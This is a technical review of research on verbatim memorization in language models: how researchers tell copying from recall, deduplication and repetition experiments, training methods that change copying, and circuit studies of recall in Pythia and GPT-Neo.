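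Another string on the list is a row of programming arguments numbered from arg1 to arg21. To continue it, the model must copy the format and count. Sequences made up mostly of whitespace can also be easy to complete. Carlini and colleagues were puzzled to find that T5, a model that fills gaps in a text, did better on sequences with 138 to 158 copies than on sequences with 159 to 196. The less frequent group consisted mainly of whitespace.

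Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, sorted a whole count to see how much of it was of this kind. They used a public list of sequences that the Pythia models had memorized, in the sense that the model reproduced 32 tokens exactly from the preceding 32. The models ranged from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and had trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile. The researchers assigned each sequence to one of three categories:

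- Recitation is the reproduction of text with at least six copies in the corpus. Typical examples are software licences, liturgy and the standard code of web pages.
- Reconstruction is the reproduction of text that follows a repeating or incrementing pattern, such as "Go Go Go" or "23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2, 25: 0xf3".
- Recollection is the reproduction of anything else, which means rare text without such a pattern.

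They chose the threshold of six copies by comparing perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. Memorized and unmemorized sequences differed most in perplexity at six copies, and hardly differed when there were very many copies. To find patterns, a program looked for elements that recur at a fixed interval or numbers that increase by a constant amount. It first converted hexadecimal numbers such as 0xf1 to decimal.

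Recitation made up most of the memorized text at every model size. Recollection's share rose from 4.49 percent in the 70-million-parameter model to 11.34 percent in the 12-billion-parameter model. The total amount of memorized text also rose, so the number of recollected sequences grew even faster. Reconstruction barely increased, so the smallest model could continue simple patterns almost as well as the largest. This would be expected if reconstruction relies on induction heads, which even two-layer models can form.

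An unpredictable prompt made memorization more likely for recitation and recollection, but not for reconstruction. Prashanth and colleagues explain that an unusual prompt tends to have only one continuation in the corpus, so it works as a unique cue. Reconstruction doesn't need an unusual prompt, since a very ordinary one can begin a pattern. This is indirect evidence that the model uses information from the prompt for reconstruction and from its weights for the other two.

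More copies made recollection more likely, but copies beyond the fifth made little difference. This is hard to reconcile with the steady rise that Carlini and colleagues found up to hundreds of copies. The discrepancy may be partly because these Pythia models were trained on deduplicated data, so the number of copies in the Pile overstates how often a sequence appeared in training.

Longer training had a similar effect to larger model size. As the 12-billion-parameter model trained, recitation fell as a share of what it had memorized, and recollection's share grew the most. If repeated exposure to common text were the only cause of memorization, recitation's share should have grown instead. About 86 percent of the way through training, reconstruction suddenly increased. The researchers suspect the model had learned more complex patterns, but they did not test this.

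The 11.34 percent figure probably overstates how much rare text the largest model had memorized. Many of the recollected sequences are legal or religious texts, which should be common. Prashanth and colleagues suggest these are slight variants of common texts, differing in translation or section number. Others are code that follows a pattern outside the two rules. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) attributed 17 percent of the rare cases they annotated to inductive patterns. Unrecognized patterns are less likely to explain the growth of recollection with model size, because the recognized ones hardly grew.

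Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, go further and suggest that the memorization of rare text may be an illusion. They trained image-recognition networks to identify a sequence's category from a picture of the Pythia models' attention weights. If the categories involved different mechanisms, their pictures should differ. With Prashanth and colleagues' categories plus a fourth for unmemorized text, the networks' lowest score for any category was 64.7 percent. With only three categories (unmemorized text, text that the model could guess from the prompt, and everything else), the lowest score was 89.0 percent.

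Three categories are easier to tell apart than four, but the gap remained after the researchers corrected for chance. When they kept Prashanth and colleagues' rule for reconstruction, the category for patterns, and merged recitation with recollection, the networks scored 87.7 percent. So the networks could distinguish patterned text from other memorized text, but couldn't reliably distinguish common text from rare.

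This doesn't show that models fail to memorize rare text. Recitation and recollection may look alike because they use the same mechanism, with rare text needing fewer exposures for some reason. The pictures also omit the MLP layers, where the two might differ. Dentan and colleagues do show that the number of copies is a poor basis for inferring a mechanism.

### Removing copied answers

A simple remedy is to search each 50-token prompt for the first few tokens of the expected continuation before giving it to the model. If they appear, the model could copy the rest, so the researcher drops the test, which removes the Mexico City chant.

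The number of tokens to search for is a compromise. Searching for a single token such as "the" would exclude almost every test, while searching for twenty would miss repetitions with small variations. Dentan and colleagues use a looser criterion for their guessable category, which includes the reconstruction patterns and sequences in which roughly half of the continuation overlaps with the prompt. The attention pictures for many of these sequences show diagonal lines in the lower layers, where the model attends from each token of a repeated phrase to its earlier occurrence. Induction heads produce lines of this kind.

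The exclusion doesn't catch counting, because the next number in a list is new each time. It also misses an answer that begins with new text and then repeats itself, since by then the model can copy from its own output. And it discards some genuine recall, because a model may have memorized a licence that repeats its own title. Counting the excluded cases separately is safer than assuming they were all copies.

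Testing a model on text outside its training data also helps show how many matches in a memorization count could be due to chance. Hayes and colleagues compared the Enron emails, which Pythia 2.8B had trained on, with 10,000 emails from a spam-detection dataset that it had not. With up to 500,000 samples per email, 4.4 percent of the Enron emails had a 90 percent chance of appearing, against only 0.3 percent of the unseen emails. A model can therefore produce unseen text by chance, but only with far more attempts. The comparison is imperfect because spam and office correspondence may not be equally easy to predict.

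*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) notes that studies of extraction often omit such controls. It also notes that Hayes and colleagues ran their control on a small Pythia model and relied on that control for claims about much larger Llama models. Each model needs its own control because a larger model might guess better.

### Completing strings that training left out

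These remedies deal with training text that a model could complete without having memorized it. Conversely, a model can complete text from its weights even though that exact text was never in its training data. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* measured how common this is by training models twice.

The researchers trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They took the first 50 tokens of every document, gave a model 25 of them and checked whether it produced the other 25. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for 151,598 sequences. They then deleted all of these sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch.

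When only exact matches of the 50 tokens were deleted, the new model still completed as many as 40 percent of the sequences. That fell to about 1 percent when every stretch of text that shared five or more consecutive tokens with one of the sequences was deleted.

After the exact deletion, the surviving completions included useful text such as famous quotations. The researchers searched the original data for a few of these, chosen at random, and found near-duplicates of every one. After the strict deletion, most of those that survived were patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. So much of the 40 percent was probably recall of text that existed in several versions, while the 1 percent was mainly continuation from the prompt. The 1 percent probably understates how much patterns contribute to an ordinary count, because the strict deletion also removed many similar lists from which the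 model could have learned the pattern.

A second experiment shows that a model can learn a text without ever seeing an intact stretch of it. The researchers chose three recent texts of about 250 tokens, including a news article about the sprinter Noah Lyles, and made up to 2,000 corrupted copies of each. After further training on copies with half of the tokens replaced by random ones, even a model with 500 million parameters could complete the original. Randomly changing the case of letters also usually worked, but cutting the text into 25-token pieces mostly failed.

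In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the study of unseen completions with OLMo-2-1B, a newer open model. To save computing power, they ran ten experiments, including this one, in a single training run of 210 billion tokens, and found negligible interference between the experiments in their tests. The model completed 74.4 percent of the sequences verbatim, though none had appeared verbatim in its training data. The sequences differed from those in the original study, so the higher figure doesn't show that newer models do this more often.

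*Language Models May Verbatim Complete* distinguishes completion from extraction. A model completes a text if it produces the right continuation, and this counts as extraction only if the text was also in the training data. But whether a text counts as being in the training data depends on how close a match one requires. A model that trained on 2,000 damaged copies of an article and can now recite the original plainly learned it from training, even if an exact search doesn't find the original. Whether the information was in the prompt matters more for distinguishing copying from recall than whether the exact string was in the corpus.

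### Whether the usual counts exaggerate

*Understanding the Interplay* argues that common measures exaggerate memorization, drawing on experiments with artificial languages in which the researchers controlled how often each pattern occurred. In one experiment, they trained Mistral 7B on three strings of different frequency. By a fixed loss threshold, the model memorized the most frequent string first, after 6 passes through the data, and the rarest last, after 12. The contextual measure gave the reverse order, because the model could already predict the frequent string well from other strings with the same structure. The same threshold indicated no memorization in a varied language and almost total memorization in a repetitive one.

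The argument that a fixed threshold confuses learning with memorization is convincing, but the evidence for how much such a threshold overstates memorization in real text is weaker. The researchers took 10,000 strings that counted as memorized by Pythia 1B and gave their beginnings to OLMo 1B, which had been trained on a different corpus. OLMo got at least 90 percent of the tokens right for 52.39 percent of the strings, and did at least as well as Pythia on 38.52 percent. The researchers concluded that such strings were predictable from context.

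That conclusion holds for the Mexico City chant. But OLMo perfectly completed two of the paper's other examples, a passage from the Acts of the Apostles and a line of web code that ends in a long checksum. A checksum is a practically random string that nobody could guess from the surrounding text, so OLMo almost certainly memorized it too, from another copy. The same is probably true of the Bible passage. The 52 percent therefore includes text that both models memorized. The paper describes OLMo's accuracy as an upper bound on what context alone could achieve.

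Other comparisons give smaller figures. GPT-2 could match about 15 percent of GPT-Neo's count. In Cooper and colleagues' test on Wikipedia, guessing could explain about a quarter of the 10-token completions but almost none of the 50-token ones. How much a count exaggerates memorization seems to depend mostly on the length of the answer and on how many lists and how much code the corpus contains, so no single correction would work for every count.

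For privacy, the total matters less than whether a particular secret can be extracted. Hayes and colleagues point out that an attacker can often check a phone number or credit card number by other means, so a correct answer on the fiftieth attempt may be as useful as one on the first. On this view, a test that wrongly counts a list of dates as memorized does little harm, but missing a card number could be serious.

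*Understanding the Interplay* responds that little of the text counted as extracted is private. It found no sensitive personal information among its examples, though one is a licence notice with a programmer's name and email address, presumably published on purpose. It also argues that sensitive text is usually rare and hard to predict, so extraction tests are less likely to find it. That may well be true of greedy tests, but then a low count from them would offer little reassurance. Sampling found up to seven times as many of the Enron emails as greedy tests did.

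The measures that subtract ordinary learning can miss privacy risks. If somebody's phone number is on several web pages, leaving out one page changes little, so the number has a low counterfactual score even if the model recites it readily. Averaging over a document can also hide a short secret. Suppose a 500-token letter contains a 10-token phone number, and training on the letter improves only the model's predictions of that number. The letter's counterfactual score would be at most 0.02, lower than that of the template article about stock options. A privacy test should therefore score the secret by itself. Hayes and colleagues did this for phone numbers in the Pile, using the preceding text as the prompt, and found that numbers with more copies were easier to extract.

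## Training experiments on repeated text and deduplication

Language models are more likely to recite text that appears many times in their training data than text that appears rarely. This correlation alone doesn't show that repetition causes memorization, because widely copied text also differs from rare text in other ways. Software licences and prayers, for example, are more formulaic than private letters. To isolate the effect of repetition, researchers change how often text occurs in the training data and train a new model. They can also test whether memorizing more text changes how well the model copies from its prompt.

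### Removing duplicates

Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, searched C4, a large collection of web pages, and other standard datasets for repeated text. Their first method finds exact repeats of at least 50 tokens. It takes the text from every position in the dataset to the end, sorts these strings alphabetically so that copies of a passage end up next to each other, and compares neighbours. Their second method finds nearly identical documents by comparing short fingerprints of their word sequences. One 61-word sentence occurred more than 60,000 times in C4.

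Models trained on the original and the deduplicated data generated text without a prompt. More than 1 percent of the output from the model trained on the original data reproduced training text word for word. The models trained on deduplicated data emitted memorized text about a tenth as often and reached the same accuracy in fewer training steps. Since there was no prompt to copy from, the drop must reflect less recall, except where the models repeated their own earlier output.

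Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* that, on average, models generated a sequence that appeared ten times in the training data about a thousand times as often as a sequence that appeared once. If the relationship followed a single power law, the rate of generation would grow with the cube of the number of copies, so removing half the copies of a sequence would cut its rate to an eighth.

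This is far steeper than the roughly logarithmic rise that Carlini and colleagues found, probably because they gave the model the beginning of each passage. In unprompted samples, the model also has to produce the beginning by chance, and extra copies make that more likely too.

### Near-duplicates and fragments

Deduplication has since become a standard step in preparing training data, but it misses many copies. If somebody changes one word in every forty, the new version shares no 50-token stretch with the original, so the exact search misses it. Comparing whole documents misses a paragraph that appears on many otherwise different pages.

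A model can learn a text from altered copies of it, as *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* showed with deliberately corrupted texts. In *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2025) found that a near-duplicate added up to 0.8 times as much to memorization as an exact duplicate. Shared wording mattered much more than shared meaning. They also found that near-duplicates are very common in real training data, even after deduplication.

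A model learns much less of a passage from separate 25-token pieces than from altered copies, perhaps because the pieces lose the passage's overall order, which a copy with scattered errors keeps. Altered copies are therefore the greater concern for privacy, because a developer who removes exact duplicates of a leaked letter may leave enough altered copies for a model to learn it.

### Why common text needs repetition

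Models memorize some rare passages after only a few exposures, while many common ones seem to need repetition. Huang, Yang and Potts inserted chosen sequences into a model's training data and also found that verbatim memorization usually takes considerable repetition. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) looked for the reason in the training process.

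They studied Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, whose developers have published the training data and checkpoints from many stages of training. For each model they chose 128 passages in four equal groups. Two groups, one of recited (common) text and one of recollected (rare) text, contained passages that the finished model could complete exactly, by the same 32-token test that Prashanth and colleagues used. The two control groups contained passages with similar numbers of copies in the training data that the model couldn't complete. The researchers excluded code and repeating patterns, which removes most passages that a model could continue by copying from the prompt.

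Every training step changes the weights slightly, and the change affects the model's predictions of all other text. Eichin and colleagues calculated how much each piece of training text in a step contributes to the change in loss on a passage x:

contribution = −|Φ| · |u| · cos(Φ, u)

Here u is what the training text causes the step to subtract from the weights, and Φ is the direction in weight space that would raise the loss on x, averaged over the step. The first factor is the passage's sensitivity to changes in the weights, the second is the size of u, and the cosine is their alignment. Training on the other text improves the model's prediction of x if the alignment is positive, makes the model partly forget x if it is negative, and doesn't affect the prediction if it is zero.

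| Passages | Copies in the training data | Alignment with training on the passage itself | Alignment with training on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recited | More than five | 0.3 to 0.4 | Negative, and falling throughout training |
| Recollected | Five or fewer | About 0.25 | Near zero |
| Controls, duplicated | More than five | About 0.18 | Near zero |
| Controls, rare | Five or fewer | About 0.18 | Near zero |

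*Average alignments in Pythia 1B for most of training, from Eichin and colleagues.*

Each exposure to a recited passage is thus unusually effective, but its effect is repeatedly undone by training on other text and by weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The model retains the passage because it sees it often enough to relearn it. The model stores a recollected passage in a way that the rest of training hardly disturbs, so a few exposures can be enough.

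This account doesn't explain why a particular rare passage avoids interference. The researchers selected the recollected passages because the finished model still retained them. Rare text that later training overwrote would have been in the control group, so the low interference may partly reflect this selection. Interference also can't be the whole explanation, because the rare controls had no more of it than the recollected passages did. In the table, the two groups differ in how much the model gained from training on the passage itself.

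The forgetting was weaker in larger models. That would help explain why Prashanth and colleagues found that recollection makes up a larger share of memorized text in larger models.

### How early memorization appears

In Pythia 1B, the loss on recited passages diverged from the loss on the controls after only 256 training steps, and the loss on recollected passages did so after about 1,000, both within the first 1 percent of training. By step 10,000, the model's top prediction was correct for more than 80 percent of the tokens in memorized passages, almost twice the share for the controls. Complete recitation took longer, since one wrong token in 32 is enough to fail the test. Around halfway through training, the model could complete almost half of the passages it would eventually memorize.

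Memorization therefore begins before a model has learned the language. Scores on a test of basic English grammar first plateaued at around step 10,000, when much of the memorizing had already happened. At Pythia's two million tokens per step, step 256 is about half a billion tokens into training, earlier than the 2.5 billion at which Olsson and colleagues first saw induction heads in other models. That comparison is rough, and a model can have a lower loss on a passage without being able to recite it. The recited passages may also have had far more copies than the duplicated controls, because both groups were only required to have at least five.

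A simple classifier can use these early signs to predict whether a model will end up memorizing a passage. Using only the passage's loss at step 10,000, it was right 84.4 percent of the time for Pythia 1B, compared with 50 percent by chance. Adding the sensitivity, update size and alignments raised this to 90.6 percent. They helped more in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, raising accuracy from 77.3 to 88.3 percent, because large models also predict unmemorized text well, which makes the loss alone less informative.

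### One attention head in a small model

The same calculation indicates which weights contributed most to memorizing a passage. Setting about one weight in 50,000 to zero left Pythia 1B able to complete almost none of the 64 memorized passages, while the loss on the controls rose by less than 0.1. But the researchers chose these weights using the same 64 passages, so it isn't clear how much other memorized text zeroing them would remove.

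The passages had benefited most from changes to the MLP layers, especially the lower ones, yet most of the weights that the researchers removed were in attention layers. Recited passages also tended to push the lower attention layers in the same direction early in training, possibly building a shared mechanism. Eichin and colleagues therefore switched off each head in the three most promising attention layers, one at a time. Most had little effect, but without the first head in the first layer, Pythia 1B could complete only five recited passages and one recollected passage.

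Removing that head also raised the loss on the controls by about 0.25, so the probability of a typical correct token fell by roughly a fifth. Exact recitation breaks easily, so some of the effect on recitation could come from general damage to the model. The head may do something needed for many tasks besides recall, such as combining neighbouring tokens into a usable cue. Eichin and colleagues did not check whether the model could still copy a random string from its prompt without the head, which would have shown whether copying also depends on it.

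The smaller Pythia models also had a single head of this kind, but the same search found no equivalent in models with 1.4 billion parameters or more. The researchers call the search naive, and a better one might succeed. They suggest that larger models have a more refined mechanism with several copies, in which case removing any one head would do little. Deleting one head would therefore probably fail as a safeguard in models of the size people use.

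### What memorizing does to copying

If memorization and copying need some of the same capacity, a model that memorizes more should copy less well. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, tested a similar prediction by training many models on 100 billion tokens each. In the main experiment, 90 percent of the tokens were unique and the other 10 percent came from a small sample of text repeated many times. For instance, the sample could be 1 percent of the total repeated 10 times, or 0.01 percent repeated 1,000 times.

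Repetition did the most damage in the middle of this range, while far fewer or far more repetitions did little. With 0.1 percent of the data repeated 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters predicted new text almost as badly as an ordinary model with 340 million. Leaving out the repeated text, which made up a tenth of the training data, would have done much less damage. The most harmful number of repetitions depended on model size. With 1,220 repetitions, the damage peaked in models with 10 to 100 million parameters, and with 122 it peaked at around a billion.

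Hernandez and colleagues suggest that a model can't memorize a large sample it has seen only a few times, and that a tiny sample takes up little of the model's capacity however often it is repeated. The model can memorize a sample between these extremes, but doing so uses much of its capacity. The damage did peak where the loss on the repeated text approached zero, which means the model had memorized it.

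They show with rough numbers why training would favour such a bad bargain. An 800-million-parameter model has a loss of about 2.0 per token on ordinary text, a model half that size has about 2.2, and memorized text has a loss of zero. If memorizing the repeated tenth makes the larger model as bad as the smaller one on everything else, its average training loss is

0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

which is still slightly below 2.0. Training minimizes this average, so it can push a model to memorize even when the model gets worse at predicting new text.

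Repeated training data harmed copying the most. The researchers gave the models the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* eleven times in a row and measured the loss, which should be low if a model can copy. When only 3 percent of the training tokens were repeats, at the most harmful frequency, some models copied as badly as ordinary models a third of their size. On new text, the same amount of repetition hurt them at most as much as a 1.15-fold reduction in size. In two-layer models trained on 50 percent repeated data, the loss at the worst point didn't fall at all from one copy of the paragraph to the next. Shortening the paragraph to 125 characters made no difference, so the prompt's length wasn't the problem.

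Repeated data also damaged the induction heads. Models trained with 3 percent repeated data had prefix-matching scores similar to those of ordinary models between half and two thirds of their size. When repeats made up a small share of the training data, this damage was again out of proportion to the damage on new text. With larger shares, general performance fell about as much as the scores did.

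The effect is easier to see in individual words. A two-layer model trained on unique text gave "ley" a probability of 68 percent at the right point in "un-Dursleyish", because "Dursley" had occurred earlier in the paragraph. The model trained with repeated data gave it 0.4 percent. Hernandez and colleagues thought that a simpler head had replaced the induction head in one of their two-layer models. But when they traced which heads contributed to each prediction, they could not tell whether the induction head had weakened or other heads were interfering with it.

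These results suggest that memorizing and copying can compete for capacity, but this is a hypothesis. Nobody measured how many parameters the memorized text occupied or watched it displace a copying circuit. The largest models had about a billion parameters, and the evidence on individual words comes from models with one or two layers. The researchers extrapolated the trend and predicted that just two repetitions would noticeably harm models with hundreds of billions of parameters. They also said the harm could be smaller, because the fits were noisy and developers train large models on far more than 100 billion tokens, which reduces the damage.

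Hernandez and colleagues took a model trained on 90 percent repeated data and trained it further on Python code. It soon lost most of what it had memorized, but it took several billion tokens to catch up with a model that had started from unique text. Eichin and colleagues likewise found that a model loses text it could recite unless training keeps restoring it.

### Training models to copy less

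An experiment in the other direction would change how a model copies and then measure the effect on its memory. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) carried out the first half. Its method, HAPAX, is named after hapax legomenon, the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. When a pair of neighbouring tokens recurs in the same stretch of training text, HAPAX ignores the model's loss on the second token of each repeat. After "owl seven" has appeared once, for example, the model's prediction of "seven" after the next "owl" doesn't count towards the loss. The repeated words remain in the model's input, but training no longer directly rewards copying them.

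The rule excluded 31.7 percent of the 41.7 billion training tokens. At the end of training, a HAPAX model with a billion parameters was 66 percent less accurate at repeating random strings than an ordinary model trained on the same data. Only one of its 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. The choice of tokens caused the drop in accuracy, since ignoring the same number at random barely affected copying. After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model repeated random strings with 93.7 percent accuracy, the randomly masked model with 93.5 percent and the HAPAX model with 13.3 percent.

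More direct methods had failed. When Şahin and colleagues penalized attention to the token that an induction head would copy, the model learned to get the same information from a neighbouring position. When they reset the weights of every induction head that appeared, the model formed new ones. As long as copying reduces the loss, a model in training seems to learn some way to do it, so removing known copying heads is unlikely to stop a model from copying if training continues.

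Eleven tasks that need factual knowledge, such as naming a country's capital after five examples, came closest to testing memory. The HAPAX model named the right capital 42.3 percent of the time and the ordinary model 29.6 percent. Across all 11 tasks, their averages were almost equal, at 18.8 and 18.1 percent. When the researchers kept the right answer out of the examples, the HAPAX model scored 21.4 percent and the ordinary model 12.4 percent.

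If the answer is never among the examples, every copied answer is wrong, so a model that copies less has an advantage even if it knows no more. This is a simpler explanation of these results than the idea that less copying leaves more room for knowledge, though the results fit both. Knowing a fact, such as that Cairo is the capital of Egypt, is also different from being able to recite a page about Cairo.

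### Giving copying its own component

*Copy-Paste Language Models* takes the opposite approach and makes copying easier. Next to the usual output layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary, it adds a component that points to an earlier position in the context and proposes the token there. The model mixes the two proposals:

p(v) = (1 − λ) · p_vocabulary(v) + λ · p_copy(v)

The model computes a new weight λ, between 0 and 1, at every step. If the usual layer gives "seven" a probability of 0.1, the copying component gives it 0.95 and λ is 0.8, the combined probability is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.78.

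On 64 random tokens repeated once, the copy-paste models with 1.7 billion parameters used four induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models of the same size. On 1,024 random tokens repeated once, an ordinary model with full attention had an average loss of 13.8 on the second copy, worse than the 10.8 from uniform guessing. The copy-paste version predicted the second copy almost perfectly.

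These models also became better at predicting tokens they had little tendency to copy. The paper gives evidence that this happened because the new component gave the training signal a second path into the model, rather than because the missing induction heads had freed capacity. In an ordinary model, the output layer loses more than 99 percent of the training signal, by the paper's measure, before it reaches the rest of the model. When the researchers blocked the second path but kept the component, about three quarters of the improvement disappeared. They also trained models that read single bytes instead of tokens, so the vocabulary was small and the output layer lost no signal. Those models used the copying component about as much but gained nothing from it. If offloading the copying had freed useful capacity, the byte models should have improved too.

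The design would help distinguish copying from recall, because λ indicates how much of each prediction comes from the copying component. A low λ wouldn't rule out copying, though, since the remaining induction heads can still copy through the usual output layer. According to the paper, such models may also reproduce sensitive or protected text from their prompts more faithfully, which is a privacy and copyright risk.

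Neither the HAPAX study nor *Copy-Paste Language Models* measured verbatim recall of training data, so the most direct test of whether copying and memorization compete is missing. It would be fairly easy to run because both teams have released their models and the training data are public. Researchers could give each modified model and its ordinary counterpart the beginnings of the same training passages and count how many each completes. If the two abilities compete for capacity, the HAPAX model should complete more than its counterpart. The passages would need to contain no repeated pairs of tokens, because HAPAX ignores the loss on such repeats and so also trains the model less to memorize them.

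## Circuit studies of recall from the weights

Random strings isolate copying because a model can only get them from its prompt. Recall is harder to isolate, since most memorized passages are also meaningful, formulaic or partly repetitive. Researchers still disagree about how recall works. Some think it depends on particular weights, heads or connections that one could find and perhaps disable. Others think a model recites a passage with the same machinery it uses to write any other text, so removing the passage would make the model worse in general.

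### A head that reads rare words

In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) looked for the parts of GPT-Neo 125M that recall memorized paragraphs. The model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. They took 442 paragraphs from a sample of the Pile for which the model, given the first 50 tokens, reproduced the last 50 exactly. They compared these with 12,422 paragraphs where the model made a mistake within the first eleven tokens of its continuation.

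They first calculated gradients, which measure how much a slight change to each weight would change the loss on a text. The gradients of memorized paragraphs were smaller overall, because the model already predicted them well, but were more concentrated in the lower layers. They then trained the model for ten steps to do worse on memorized paragraphs while keeping its predictions on the others unchanged. Changing only the 0.1 percent of weights with the largest gradients worked at least as well as changing all of them, and did less damage to the model's predictions on other text. Changing a random 0.1 percent didn't work. This is their strongest evidence that recall depends on particular weights.

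Head 2 in layer 1 (counting from zero) stood out from the other components. It attends mostly to rare tokens. When Stoehr and colleagues ranked the tokens of each prompt by how common they were in the corpus, the head's attention had a correlation of −0.97 with frequency. In the text of a newsletter form, it attended to "Washington", "Subscribe" and "email" and largely ignored punctuation and common words. The researchers suggest that the model may build a signature of a paragraph from its rare words and use it to look up the rest. An induction head instead searches for an earlier occurrence of the current token.

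Changing the prompt gave some support to this idea. Replacing the word "email" with a random token made the model go wrong 45 tokens earlier, even though the word was about 20 tokens before the end of the prompt. But Stoehr and colleagues did not switch the head off to see whether recitation stopped. Eichin and colleagues later switched off heads in Pythia models and found that recitation depended on a first-layer head only in the smaller models.

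Some of the 442 paragraphs also involve copying. In one, a sign-up form from the magazine *The Nation*, the prompt includes a sentence offering "three actions in your inbox every week" and ends partway through a repeat of it. The model can finish the repeated sentence by copying. It then adds a thank-you message and an appeal for subscriptions, which are not in the prompt and must come from the weights. When the researchers replaced one token in the prompt, the model wrote "03 in your inbox every week", followed by the same thank-you message. The replacement token was probably "03", which the model copied before reciting again. A gradient calculated over the whole continuation therefore reflects both copying and recitation. Dentan and colleagues also found that 54 percent of the samples in this dataset were code, which is full of repeated names and fixed syntax.

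### Starting a recital and continuing it

Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, studied the same model at a finer scale, examining the roughly 32,500 connections between its components. From about 16 million Wikipedia extracts in the Pile, they kept the 4,047 that the model completed perfectly, again with 50 tokens of prompt and 50 of continuation. They then shortened each prompt until the continuation no longer resembled the original, which located the point where one more token would make the model recite the original.

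They used these points to build two sets of contrasting prompts, one about starting a recitation and the other about keeping to the memorized text after that.

| Set | Prompt and prediction | Contrasting prompt and prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Starting | "Kim Woon-sung … is a South Korean fencer" leads to "who", though the memorized text has a full stop | "Seong Nak-gun … is a South Korean sprinter", not memorized, leads to a full stop |
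| Continuing | "Marek … is a Polish weightlifter." leads to "He", as in the memorized text | "Marek … is a Polish weightlifter who" leads to "competed", which leaves the memorized text |

*Shortened examples from Lasy and colleagues.*

They then searched for the connections responsible for the difference between the two predictions:

1. Run the model on both prompts and record what each component sends to later components.
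2. For every connection, estimate how much the prediction would change if the connection carried its value from the other prompt. Testing all 32,500 separately would take too long, so the researchers estimated the effects from gradients.
3. Rank the connections by estimated effect, and actually swap the values on the top ones.
4. Find the smallest set that produces at least 85 percent of the full effect. This set is the circuit.

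The score for the last step is called faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

Here b and b′ are the model's scores on the two kinds of prompt, and m is its score when only the circuit's connections are swapped. For example, the model chose the memorized token about 97 percent of the time on one kind of prompt and 12.7 percent on the other. Swapping the values in one circuit lowered the rate from 97 to 12.9 percent, so the circuit's faithfulness was (12.9 − 97) / (12.7 − 97), or almost exactly 1.

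The smallest circuit for starting a recital had 141 connections, 0.43 percent of the total, and the smallest for continuing one had 14. The starting circuit also controlled continuation, and the example above comes from that test. The continuing circuits worked poorly on the prompts about starting, with a faithfulness of 0.41 for the 14-connection circuit and 0.73 for a larger one with 141 connections. Lasy and colleagues suggest that a compact trigger determines when the model recites, while the text itself is stored more widely. If so, a safeguard might work better if it targeted the trigger.

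The circuits may be less specific to recall than this suggests. After "weightlifter." almost any fluent model would begin a new sentence with "He", and after "weightlifter who" it would choose a verb. The 14 connections may therefore do little more than carry the latest word forward. That would explain why so few are enough, and why corrupting them reduced the share of correct memorized tokens in recitation of computer code from 77.6 to 10.2 percent. In the reverse test, restoring the connections raised that share only from 9.9 to 12.8 percent.

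The results also depend heavily on the method. With other ways of scoring the starting prompts, the smallest faithful circuits contained 6 to 17 percent of all connections. Lasy and colleagues set aside any circuit with more than 5 percent as too noisy. Their compact circuits performed badly when the researchers replaced values with zeros or averages instead of values from the contrasting prompt.

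### Recall as ordinary prediction

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) make the main case for the opposing view in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*. They argue that memorization is "intertwined with the LM's general capabilities", and that a model largely reconstructs a memorized passage with features it learned from other text.

They took Pythia models partway through training and continued training each one twice on the same data, except that in one run they replaced a few training examples with new passages. The other run was a control that showed how the model behaved without those passages. They used 100 passages of 256 tokens from articles, papers, novels and code published after the Pile, and a second version of each with its tokens shuffled. They measured memorization by the longest stretch that the model could continue word for word. They discarded any prompt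 that already contained the first eight tokens of the answer, which rules out most copying from the prompt.

After a single exposure, the 6.9-billion-parameter model reproduced at most only about 12 tokens of an original passage and 5 of a shuffled one. These figures come from training steps with 128 examples each, and the model memorized less when a step contained more examples. Pythia's actual training used 1,024 examples per step, so the effect there would probably be smaller.

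This seems to contradict Pythia's ability to complete many sequences that occur only once or twice in its training data. Huang and colleagues sampled sequences that the 6.9-billion-parameter model had memorized and examined the rarest 6 percent by hand.

| Type | Share | Example | Likely source of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 54% | Standard code that reads and sets a named variable | The form from the weights, the name from the prompt |
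| Variation | 21% | A psalm with unusual verse numbering | The weights, from other versions |
| Induction | 17% | Rows of numbers that each rise by one | The prompt |
| Composition | 8% | Drug abbreviations joined into combinations | Both |

*Types and shares from Huang and colleagues.*

Versions of the model saved before it reached these sequences in training could already write them, or something very close, so the model had not learned them from a single exposure. In the table, only the variations, about a fifth of the cases, look like recall of a whole text. In the rest, the prompt supplies at least part of the answer, and in most of those the model puts copied names into a form it has learned.

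Models further along in training memorized longer stretches from the same number of exposures, as one would expect if memorization draws on general ability. In most comparisons, the models also memorized less of a shuffled passage than of the original, although both contain the same rare words. Rare words may help a model find a passage, but they don't explain why models memorize ordinary prose more easily than shuffled text.

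### What each recited token depends on

Huang and colleagues next used activation patching on a 160-million-parameter model to test how much a recitation depends on the prompt that started it. While the model recited a passage, they replaced its internal state at one token of the original prompt, in one layer, with a state from unrelated text. If the next token changed, it had depended on the original state.

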